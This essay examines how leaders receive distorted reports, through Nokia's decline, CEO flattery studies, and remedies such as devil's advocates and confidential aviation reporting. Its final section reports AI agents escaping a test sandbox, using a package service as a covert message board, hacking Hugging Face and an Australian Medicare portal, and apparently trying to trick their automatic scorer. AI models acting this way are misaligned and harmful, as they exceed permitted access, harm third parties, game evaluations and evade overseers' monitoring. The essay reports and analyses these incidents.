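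## Fear and flattery in companies: Nokia and studies of chief executives

A manager who brings bad news to the head of a company risks his job, budget or standing among colleagues, but hardly ever his freedom. If managers still hide what they know, a leader can be badly misinformed without threatening anyone with prison. Companies are also easier to study than dictatorships, because researchers can question both those who gave false reports and those who received them.

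*Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) is a study of Nokia, the Finnish phone maker. Nokia's share of world smartphone sales fell from 49% in 2007 to 34% in 2010, while Apple's rose from 3% to 16%. Between November 2012 and February 2014, Vuori and Huy held 76 interviews with Nokia's former chief executive, three of his most senior colleagues, middle managers, engineers and outside consultants.

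### What each side knew

Nokia's top managers knew about the iPhone roughly a year before Apple launched it in 2007. The chief executive raised the lack of touch screens at every meeting of his executive group. He and his colleagues also saw that the iPhone's main strength was its operating system, which Apple had developed over many years for its computers. Nokia's system, Symbian, was old and hard to work with. The company ran 40 to 50 phone projects a year, and each needed its own changes, so programmers kept patching Symbian and never had time to rebuild it. A replacement called MeeGo was years away.

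The software managers knew how slowly the work was going. One recalled that a supervisor had told him to move the points on a chart to make progress look better to the executives. Others hid poor results from user tests or built demonstrations that faked progress. When two units were both running late, one would keep quiet and hope the other would have to admit it first.

One top manager said the phones came out a year or two late, but people in meetings always said they were a month or two from completion. If a phone is expected in two months, there seems to be no reason to start a repair that takes six. Nokia's first touch-screen phone was about 18 months late, which was enough time for three six-month repairs.

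| | Top managers | Middle managers |
|---|---|---|
| Understood well | Apple's and Google's plans | The state of Nokia's software |
| Misjudged | How fast Nokia could build software | How good the iPhone was |
| Were afraid of | Competitors and investors | Their superiors and one another |
| Told the other group | That Symbian could compete | That the software would soon be ready |

The middle managers seem to have been honestly mistaken about the iPhone. Several thought it was a bad phone because it couldn't use the fast 3G networks. But their superiors had encouraged this view. The chief executive said publicly in 2007 that he had seen nothing from Apple that required Nokia to change its thinking. Another top manager explained that he couldn't admit Symbian was no good because sales would suffer and the staff had to believe in it. Saddam had similarly let his generals think he still had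 chemical weapons.

### Fear without prisons

Most of the middle managers said they had been afraid of their superiors. They said Nokia's chairman, its chief executive until 2006, shouted at people in front of their colleagues. He once told a hall full of development staff that 15% of them would be gone within a year if things went on as they were. Another executive hit a table so hard that the fruit on it flew off. Because of frequent reorganisations, people had to reapply for their own jobs. When one software manager suggested criticising a top manager's decision, his colleague answered that he had a family and small children.

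Most of the people Vuori and Huy interviewed had seen such outbursts or heard about them. *Silenced by Fear* (2009), a paper on silence at work by Kish-Gephart and colleagues that Vuori and Huy cite, argues that people can learn to fear authority from stories of what happened to others. If so, a few outbursts could keep people quiet throughout a large company.

One manager who kept quiet about a problem said he had known that silence would hurt him more in the end, and compared it to putting off the dentist. Subordinates in the formal models give whichever report serves them best. This manager apparently knew which report that was but could not bring himself to give it, so a better bonus might not have led him to speak up.

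Some managers did speak up. A leader in the MeeGo group told his superiors to expect a delay of at least six months, and they told him to work faster. Another refused to promise the impossible and lost some of his responsibilities, because someone else was always willing to promise it. Top managers preferred people who made such promises, who were often young and new to the job. One top manager admitted to what amounts to motivated reasoning: he had believed the promises partly because he found the alternative horrible, since Nokia would have to buy its software from outside and become a mere maker of hardware.

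The executives were also easy to fool because none of them was a software engineer. Vuori and Huy compare them with Steve Jobs, who also frightened his staff at Apple but understood the iPhone too well for them to mislead him about it. Their evidence on Apple came from published accounts, so the comparison only suggests that the problem was fear combined with ignorance.

### Two convenient stories

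Vuori and Huy began their interviews two years after Nokia had replaced its chief executive, when everyone knew the outcome. The top managers said their subordinates had misled them, and the subordinates said they had known the truth but had been afraid to tell it. These accounts support each other, but they suit the people who gave them, as did those of Iraq's captured generals. Both groups may simply have misjudged how hard the software was to develop.

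To guard against hindsight, Vuori and Huy asked interviewees for particular incidents and looked for documents from the time. They found private notes from 2005 to 2007 that mentioned fear, a 2007 report in which a consultant complained of a lack of courage, and a former employee's 2008 book about the "atmosphere of fear". So the interviewees did not invent the fear afterwards, though these documents are weaker evidence that any particular report was false. Vuori and Huy also sent their findings to 331 former managers and asked especially for disagreement. Only 37 replied, and 34 of them agreed with the findings.

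The chairman's temper was not new either. He had run the company from 1992 to 2006, while it came to dominate the industry, and people had apparently feared him for much of that time. Fear alone can't explain both the rise and the fall. Perhaps fear did less damage while Nokia competed mainly on radio technology, which it knew well. One of the two interviewees who doubted Vuori and Huy's explanation had worked on radio technology before 2007 and had seen nothing like what they described there.

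Other phone makers did badly too. Between 2007 and 2010, Nokia's share of the market for all mobile phones fell from 38% to 29%, but Motorola's fell from 14% to 2% and Sony Ericsson's from 9% to 3%. Vuori and Huy did not study whether managers at those companies were afraid. If they weren't, fear wasn't necessary for a phone maker to lose to Apple and Google. Vuori and Huy don't claim that fear was the only cause of Nokia's decline.

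Still, Nokia meets the four tests better than most of the Iraqi and Russian cases do. People who shaded reports have admitted it, and people who received the reports say they believed them. One top manager called the failure of the N97, the 2009 phone that Nokia meant to beat the iPhone, a sudden and unexpected "cold shower". A true report might also have changed the decision, because Nokia did change course once its leaders realised that they could not fix Symbian. It hired a new chief executive in September 2010, and five months later he agreed to use Microsoft's software. An earlier change may not have saved the phone business, since Nokia still sold it to Microsoft after making the switch, in a deal announced in 2013.

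### Flattery from other executives

*Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) studied flattery instead of fear, in several hundred American companies. In January 2001, Park and colleagues sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 companies with sales above $100 million, and 572 replied. After excluding those who left within three years or had too few answers from their directors, they had 451. They also heard from 3,135 directors and senior managers who dealt with these chief executives.

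The researchers asked this second group how often in the past year they had exaggerated a compliment to the chief executive about his strategic insight or overstated their agreement with him. On average, they reported exaggerating compliments 3.6 times and overstating agreement 3.3 times. One manager told the researchers that he had praised a chief executive for leading his company through a difficult period, but had not mentioned that the whole industry was recovering at the time.

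To measure overconfidence, Park and colleagues asked both groups to rate the chief executive's judgement and leadership, and subtracted the others' rating from his own. Then they tracked how much his company's strategy changed over the next two years. They judged this by its spending on advertising, research and plant, its overheads, its debt and its range of products.

| | Correlation |
|---|---|
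| Chief executive's social status and flattery received | 0.31 |
| Flattery received and overconfidence | 0.24 |
| Overconfidence and change of strategy | −0.26 |
| Flattery received and change of strategy | −0.29 |

These correlations are modest. If the measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.24 means that about 58% of the more flattered half of chief executives are more overconfident than the median, compared with 42% of the less flattered half. About 59% of the more flattered half change strategy less than the median, compared with 41% of the less flattered half.

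Park and colleagues focused mainly on companies that were doing worse than their competitors. They found that the overconfidence that came with flattery made chief executives of these companies less likely to change strategy, and that the companies' poor results tended to continue. They also estimated that in such companies, a chief executive who received one standard deviation more flattery than average was 64% more likely to lose his job. If the usual risk were 10%, his would be about 16%. That is a surprisingly large effect, given how many steps there are between flattery and dismissal.

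The simple correlations also leave open the possibility that flattery affects strategy in some way other than by making chief executives overconfident, or that something else causes both the flattery and the reluctance to change. If overconfidence were the only link, the correlation between flattery and change of strategy should be about −0.06 (0.24 times −0.26), but it is −0.29. These figures cover successful companies as well as struggling ones, so they don't refute the theory.

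Park and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Those who flattered their chief executives did not privately think them any worse at their jobs. Adjusting for chief executives' narcissism or need for deference made no difference. Adjusting for their overconfidence a year earlier, which was known for 313 of them, made no difference either, so it is less likely that overconfidence simply attracted the flattery. But a survey can't rule out causes it didn't measure. To settle the matter, researchers would have to flatter some chief executives, chosen at random, and not others.

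Most of the flatterers were directors and managers at other companies who might one day want a recommendation for a board seat. The effects were much the same when Park and colleagues left the chief executives' own subordinates out of the analysis. Flattered chief executives also heard about as much bad news as others did, by their own count and their colleagues'. These counts don't measure how gently people put the news, but flattery seems to have done harm by making chief executives more confident, not by hiding facts from them. Praise from foreign leaders or old friends could do the same to a dictator, even if every official report were honest.

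### What a company has that a dictatorship lacks

Employees can quit, which should make them more willing to challenge their bosses, and at Nokia this was partly true. One software leader had earned millions of euros and was independent enough to confront top managers directly, but they sidelined him. Most of his colleagues could not find a comparable job without leaving Finland.

A chief executive also gets information from the market, but it often comes late. Huge sales of Nokia's old-fashioned keyboard phones reassured its managers while they were falling behind on software. Vuori and Huy expect more honesty on flight decks and in emergency wards, where a false report does harm at once, than in businesses, where it can go unnoticed for months.

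The board of directors is supposed to watch the chief executive on behalf of the shareholders, and unlike Saddam's or Putin's advisers, it can dismiss him. But Park and colleagues found that some outside directors also exaggerated their admiration for chief executives. The threat of dismissal can also make reporting worse. A top manager at Nokia said that executives who missed their quarterly targets would soon lose their positions, and he and his colleagues passed that pressure on to the people below them.

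In a free country, people who flatter their leader can still complain about him to outsiders. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a later study by Keeves, Westphal and McDonald found that managers who flatter their chief executive soon come to resent him. The Daily Herald's *Bosses, be warned* adds that they were more likely to admit having criticised him to journalists. A chief executive might therefore learn from the press what his managers think of him.

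Inside the company, the chief executive still decides who gets promoted and whose project survives, and people who admire him may agree with him without expecting a reward. Many of them also own shares. Suppose an engineer has shares worth $400,000 and knows that a new product doesn't work. If he says so, the delay will cut the share price by 10%. If he doesn't, the product will fail next year and the price will fall by 40%. If he has to keep his shares until then, he would lose $40,000 by speaking and $160,000 by staying silent, so it is in his financial interest to speak. But if he can sell before the launch, silence costs him nothing. Even if he can't sell, he has a strong reason to hope that he is wrong about the product, and so does everyone he might tell.

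## Ways to get unwelcome reports to the top

Asking people to be honest does little for an engineer who would lose his bonus by it, or for an officer who has seen others go to prison. Governments, armies and airlines have therefore tried to change who reports to whom, and what happens to people afterwards. They keep several separate sources, appoint someone to argue against the prevailing view, protect those who report trouble, or make departments debate in front of the leader. Which of these helps depends on why the subordinate's report is wrong:

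| | He doesn't know | He knows and is afraid | He knows and wants to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent channels | Helps if another channel knows | Helps if the others have less to fear | Helps if the others have less to gain |
| Appointed critic | Helps if the critic spots the mistake | Helps a little, since objecting is the critic's job | Helps a little, for the same reason |
| Protected reporting | No help | Helps | Little help |
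| Debate between departments | Helps if one of them knows | Helps if they can safely disagree | Helps, since rivals can expose a flattering report |

None of them helps if the leader hears the truth and discounts it.

### Several channels, one patron

Suppose an intelligence service reports an unwelcome truth with probability 0.3. If a leader has n such services and each decides independently whether to report it, the probability that none of them does is 0.7ⁿ, so he hears the truth at least once with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

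| Services | At least one reports the truth | Most report the truth | At least one does, if all depend on the same patron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 22% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 16% | 30% |

If five intelligence services all take their line from the same patron, they either all tell the truth or all shade it, so five are no better than one. They can even be worse, because their agreement looks like confirmation. For example, a ruler might think there is a 50% chance that a foreign city will resist him, and all five services tell him it won't. The services never raise a false alarm, but if the city were going to resist, each would have a 70% chance of saying it won't. Because they share a patron, he should still put the chance of resistance at 41%, but he will put it at 14% if he wrongly thinks they are independent.

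Even when intelligence services are independent, a leader may hear one true report and four false ones. If he goes with the majority, he does worse with five of these services than with one. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau was right but in the minority on Iraq's nuclear programme.

Saddam's rival security organisations and the party were independent of the generals and would gladly have told him about a plot, because he wanted to hear about plots. But they were no freer than the generals to tell him the truth about the army's condition, since everyone's career and safety depended on him or Qusay. The men who found that the repaired vehicles would not start reported to Qusay, who did not pass the news on.

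Putin received reports from the FSB, the SVR, military intelligence and Medvedchuk. All of them owed their positions or prospects to him, and services that disagreed reportedly had to agree on one answer before reporting to him. Even so, if the stories about Naryshkin's request for a delay and Kozak's warning are true, Putin heard at least one unwelcome report, and more channels would not have helped him.

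Separate channels can also come to report the same thing without a patron. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria surprised Israel, where military intelligence had dominated the assessment of threats. In response, according to *7 October* (Bar, 2024), the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and the Shin Bet, its domestic one, got their own analysts and the right to send estimates and raw intelligence directly to political leaders. Over the years, Bar writes, the intelligence services returned to consensus.

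### The critic whose job is to disagree

Israel's other remedy was a unit inside military intelligence, set up in 1974 to check and contradict the other branches' conclusions. According to Al Majalla, its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite turned out to be true. An officer in such a unit needs less courage to object than other officers do, because objecting is his job.

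On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, invaded southern Israel and surprised the country again. The head of the army's devil's advocate unit had warned four times in the previous three weeks that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were papers he sent to all the senior decision-makers in the army and government. The unit was weak by then. Bar says the army had reduced the unit's size and its commander's rank, and The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* puts its staff at a handful.

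The man who gave the warnings had apparently spotted a change and reported it, and his superiors did not act on it. But a "confrontation" could have meant rocket fire, and nothing in these accounts shows that he foresaw an invasion. According to The Jerusalem Post, the army's inquiries found that the main failure was that nobody at any level had considered a mass invasion. Hamas had come close to launching one three times since April 2022, and Israeli intelligence learned of this only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners. So ignorance explains part of the failure, and a critic working from the same files as everyone else can correct only some of it.

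A permanent critic is also easy to discount. Suppose an agency makes 20 judgements a year and one is badly wrong. If the critic attacks all 20, a reader learns nothing from his objections, because each judgement still has a 5% chance of being the bad one. If he attacks only four, including the bad one, the chance for each of those four is 25%. A unit ordered to contradict everything will find it hard to be that selective.

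The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment about a compensation case. Each participant read arguments that she thought came from other members of her group, but the experimenters had written them beforehand. On the first ballot, two of the others agreed with her that the compensation should be low. A third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high sum. In some groups the high sum was B's real opinion, and in others the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases. Afterwards the participant listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and separated her own ideas from paraphrases of what others had said.

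The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. In a second experiment, as Varol (2018) summarises it, only sincere dissent improved the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. Even when participants knew that the devil's advocate believed what he was arguing, he had less effect than an ordinary dissenter. This is discouraging for the head of the Israeli unit, who probably believed his own arguments. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that someone who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending.

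Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey got a similar result with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, whom they put in groups of three. Members of some groups agreed from the start and members of others didn't, and some groups used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop people from looking mainly for information that supported their preference.

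These experiments lasted hours at most, and nobody in them risked a career. They show that dissent can make colleagues think, but not that it can make a commander move troops. Sincere dissenters in Israel did no better than the official one. Lawfare describes a young non-commissioned officer who sent her superiors three warnings over six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, a lieutenant colonel answered warnings from a sergeant in signals intelligence with "It sounds imaginary to me". The non-commissioned officer and the sergeant were both junior, and neither had a direct line to the prime minister.

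### Reporting without punishment

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had earlier narrowly missed the same mountain. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that their company quickly warned its own pilots but not other airlines. The industry had no system for passing on the warning.

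The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation, so it was the obvious body to collect such warnings, but it also punishes pilots who break its rules. A pilot who describes a near miss is often admitting a mistake. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, fought his own bureaucracy for immunity strong enough to get people to talk. In April 1976 the FAA and the space agency NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for it, but NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, receives the reports.

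A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant who sees something unsafe can report it to NASA. Filing within ten days can protect the sender from FAA penalties for certain violations, according to AVweb's *ASRS*. At least two qualified people assess each report, according to SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. NASA then removes everything that could identify the sender, returns the strip of the form with the sender's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original report, according to Boldmethod, a flight-training site. NASA also sends alerts about particular hazards and publishes anonymous extracts from the reports in a monthly bulletin.

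In 2012 Linda Connell, director of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, told NBAA, a business aviation association, that the system had received a million reports in 36 years without once breaking a reporter's confidence (NBAA 2012). She also credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey 2021), by her successor, presents the system as a model for other fields.

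It is much harder to show that the system prevents accidents. Flying became safer over the same decades, but aircraft, radar and training also improved. The number of reports isn't a reliable measure of safety either, because reporting is voluntary. If pilots report a tenth of all near misses one year and a fifth the next, the count doubles although flying is no more dangerous. The best-supported claim is that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers if they trust the protection.

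A personalist ruler would struggle to copy this system. The FAA could hand the reports to an agency it didn't control, and pilots could believe the promise of anonymity because courts and Congress backed it. No Iraqi agency could have promised to keep an officer's identity from Saddam. Anonymity also depends on how many people could have written a report. Thousands of pilots might have reported a confusing chart, but only a few officers could have written that the Iraqi air force would be finished by the end of 1996.

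The system can't reveal problems that nobody has noticed, and it would have done little to correct the FSB officers who sincerely expected to live in Kyiv. It also doesn't give an ambitious subordinate a reason to report bad news, since he gains more by pleasing his superior than by avoiding a penalty.

### Making departments argue

The political scientist Tyler Jost, in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), asks why some states misjudge the wars and crises they start more often than others. By his count, states have failed to achieve their goals in over half of the international crises they have started since the Second World War. His explanation is the set of rules that connects a leader with his diplomats, soldiers and spies, which can take three main forms:

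- In an integrated design, the departments sit on the bodies that make decisions, and can see and challenge each other's information.
- In a siloed design, each department reports to the leader but can't check what the others tell him.
- In a fragmented design, the leader largely decides without them, so officials have little reason to find things out or speak up.

Jost classified the institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. States with integrated designs were significantly less likely to start a crisis and fail to get what they wanted. Mastro (2025) writes in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a review of Jost's book, that a country's design predicted this better than whether it was a democracy. Nearly two in five leaders changed their country's design, mostly after years in office, so the design isn't simply a fixed national tradition or a matter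 of the leader's personality.

Mao Zedong is the most useful case because he was a personalist ruler who tried two ways of organising the advice he received. In the spring of 1962 he learned that Chiang Kai-shek, the ruler of Taiwan, was preparing to attack the mainland. Mao brought in the army and the foreign ministry, who talked fairly freely. The diplomats suspected that Chiang was acting without American support. They asked the Americans through China's ambassador in Warsaw, and President Kennedy approved a reply confirming that he was. Mao mobilised troops openly but did not attack.

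By 1969 Mao distrusted his officials, and the Cultural Revolution, his campaign against the party establishment, had wrecked the foreign policy bureaucracy. He feared a Soviet attack and had his troops ambush a Soviet force on the border in March, expecting Moscow to back down. The Soviet Union escalated instead, and by autumn it was hinting at nuclear war. In ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost says that the Soviet records from before the ambush contain no sign of a planned attack. Chinese diplomats had quietly doubted that the threat was so serious. Mao was older in 1969 and faced a different opponent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the institutions, but it shows that a dictator can sometimes get candid advice.

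Jost told ChinaTalk that officials in a fragmented system become yes-men or, if they can't tell what the boss believes, write something bland enough to be safe whatever happens. A sensible leader would discount such reports, but people enjoy hearing that they were right. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China’s International Crises* (Jost 2023) explains that officials in a siloed system are instead tempted to serve their own department.

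Saddam's security services fit the siloed design, but his government was closer to the fragmented one on American intentions, which he insisted on judging himself. Russia's Security Council did not plan the invasion, so judging Russia by the council's integrated design on paper would make Putin look better advised than he was.

Leaders have a reason to avoid the integrated design, because well-informed officials who talk to each other can also oppose the leader in public or remove him. Jost argues that leaders choose this design only when they don't see such officials as a threat. Elected leaders can fear their officials too. Lyndon Johnson moved decisions on Vietnam from the National Security Council to informal lunches, after his government's war games had repeatedly indicated that bombing would not make North Vietnam give up.

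Jost's statistics are harder to interpret because a leader who distrusts his officials may also be more reckless. Such a leader would have bad institutions and fail in crises even if the institutions did no harm. Mastro objects that Jost credits officials with clearer knowledge than they usually have. American intelligence agencies, for example, debated the 2002 Estimate on Iraq together and still got it wrong.

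Mastro also objects that motivated reasoning can lead a leader to dismiss even an accurate report. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues similarly that in Israel, the worldviews and political priorities of civilian leaders explain whether they challenge, discount or ignore a warning. A prime minister who has built his policy on the assumption that an enemy wants quiet has a reason to discount warnings to the contrary, even from a better committee.

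## What the heads of AI developers are told

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. A company such as OpenAI can run thousands of agents at once, and no chief executive could follow what they all do. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, depends on other people to tell him how a new model did in its tests, whether it has broken into somebody's computers, and whether the company has kept its promises about safety.

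### What ties the staff to the company

OpenAI's researchers have the same reasons to please their chief executive as employees elsewhere, including shares whose value depends on the next release. They could probably find other jobs more easily than Nokia's programmers could, though. Many people also join AI developers because they expect the technology to transform the world and want a careful company to build it first. They might keep quiet about a problem for reasons unrelated to money, because a delay could let a more reckless competitor win.

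Shares can also keep people quiet after they leave. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. He may have signed them without reading them closely. If so, nobody had told him about a rule that discouraged criticism of his own company. OpenAI dropped the terms.

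Several prominent insiders had quit by then and accused the company of abandoning its principles, according to Fortune (2024). When critics leave first, the people who stay will agree with the chief executive more often, even if none of them slants a report.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*). In this case the chief executive was the subordinate, reporting to the board. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later accused him of withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and sometimes lying outright. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024).

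The ChatGPT story does not clearly meet all four tests. Altman knew about the launch, and if Toner is right, he didn't tell the board. But OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, so he may have thought it too minor to mention. The directors also might not have stopped the launch if they had known about it.

Some of the complaints came from Altman's senior colleagues. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had both questioned whether he was suitable for the job, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2025 Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He said he had kept it from Altman for fear that Altman would make the problems disappear. The memo gave the directors information that had not passed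 through Altman, but it needed checking as much as a flattering report would have, because most of the evidence came from Murati and Sutskever had not checked some of it with the other people involved.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. He was back within days. Fortune later described the staff as "marching in lockstep". Many of them admired him, but they also had other reasons to sign. Employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale might well have collapsed without him. The board had barely explained its decision, so most of them could not judge it. Murati and Sutskever signed too, so evidently some people signed despite doubts about Altman's candour.

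OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and announced in March 2024 that the firm had found a breakdown of trust but no conduct that required Altman's removal. According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker article, the investigation produced no written report and Altman's allies now fill the board. The board can still dismiss him, so he is not a personalist ruler, but its members know that the last directors who tried nearly lost the company.

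### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. The agents got out through Artifactory, a service meant to supply them with software packages. They also used it as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate from one another.

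OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the first signs to May. By 26 May, agents in training had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the agents' messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network, and advised that the test could continue.

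Artifactory broke down on 4 July because of the agents' activity. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Within a day agents were on the internet again, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that much of the work took only 13 hours.

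OpenAI wrote that in early July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But its on-call staff had found the board more than a week earlier, so the information had not reached even the people in charge of them. OpenAI's wording does not make clear what Altman knew.

Agents often cheat in tests, so the on-call staff may have thought this was one more case. None of this is evidence that they distorted what they reported. OpenAI attributes part of the trouble to the behaviour itself, which didn't fit its usual categories of safety or security incident and took several specialist teams to recognise. In effect, OpenAI had unintentionally compartmentalised the information. It concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

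Months before the attack, two other employees did email senior executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed.

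The Times saw the messages, so this is better evidence than most anonymous recollections, although the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. It doesn't show that the two employees foresaw an attack on another company or that they wrote to Altman. Employees told the Times that he was not closely involved in security and that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions. But if the account is accurate, the executives heard the warning and put the release date first, so the problem was not that loyal subordinates kept quiet.

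Outsiders also had trouble being heard. Researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The head of another team said his team's warning made no progress until he contacted friends inside the company.

### What the outside investigators could see

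OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, to examine the attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

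OpenAI says the agents broke into Hugging Face to find the solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they did it mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The two explanations suggest different fixes, since hiding the answers better would not stop an agent from looking for the scorer.

METR can say little about who knew what. OpenAI limited METR's examination to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May. OpenAI's own investigation was also out of scope, and the company could remove non-public information from the published text. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

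METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It admitted that it needs good relations with AI companies and had worried that a harsh report would discourage them from inviting investigators again. It said this affected some editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. METR is only partly an independent channel, because its staff don't rely on Altman for promotion but still need access from companies like his.

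### The Medicare portal

A few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines, and it broke in when it could not get some of the data. The agent read files that were not public, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records.

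| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved | 20 July | 11 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| OpenAI's part becomes public | 21 July | 24 September |

OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare break-in and another 30 to report it. It noticed only because it was reviewing old records after the attack on Hugging Face. It reported the Hugging Face attack much faster once it understood what had happened, but Hugging Face had already announced that break-in on 16 July and was looking for the culprit, whereas nobody in Australia was looking for one. The Medicare dates come mainly from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

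ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts". The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave much the same reason to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

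Kwon's explanation is plausible, but it also suits OpenAI because it makes the delay sound like diligence. Staff may just as easily have hoped to avoid a scandal. Nothing published so far shows when Altman first heard the news, or that anyone held it back to protect him.

The Australian government was slow as well. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI sent its email to an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Officials then spent several days checking the claim, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. They had no shares in OpenAI and no wrongdoing of their own to hide, but like OpenAI's staff, they wanted to be sure before they told anyone important.

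OpenAI has since promised to tell those affected by an incident before it fully understands what happened. Around the end of September, it reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. By the time of the hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

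On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns raised by its own researchers. The week before, it had disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. The researchers' concerns therefore reached someone who had the power to cancel a release and did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's staff tell their leaders only what they want to hear.

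Executives had dismissed the earlier warning about monitoring because of a release date. By September the researchers could point to a real attack, and ignoring them had become riskier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the Alabama attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents. It would be more impressive if OpenAI cancelled a release because of a test result when nobody outside the company was watching.

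### Other developers

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. Google and Meta have also reported that models escaped their tests and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. The New York Times does not list xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among these companies. xAI's models may not have done this, or the company may not have looked for such incidents or may not have disclosed them.

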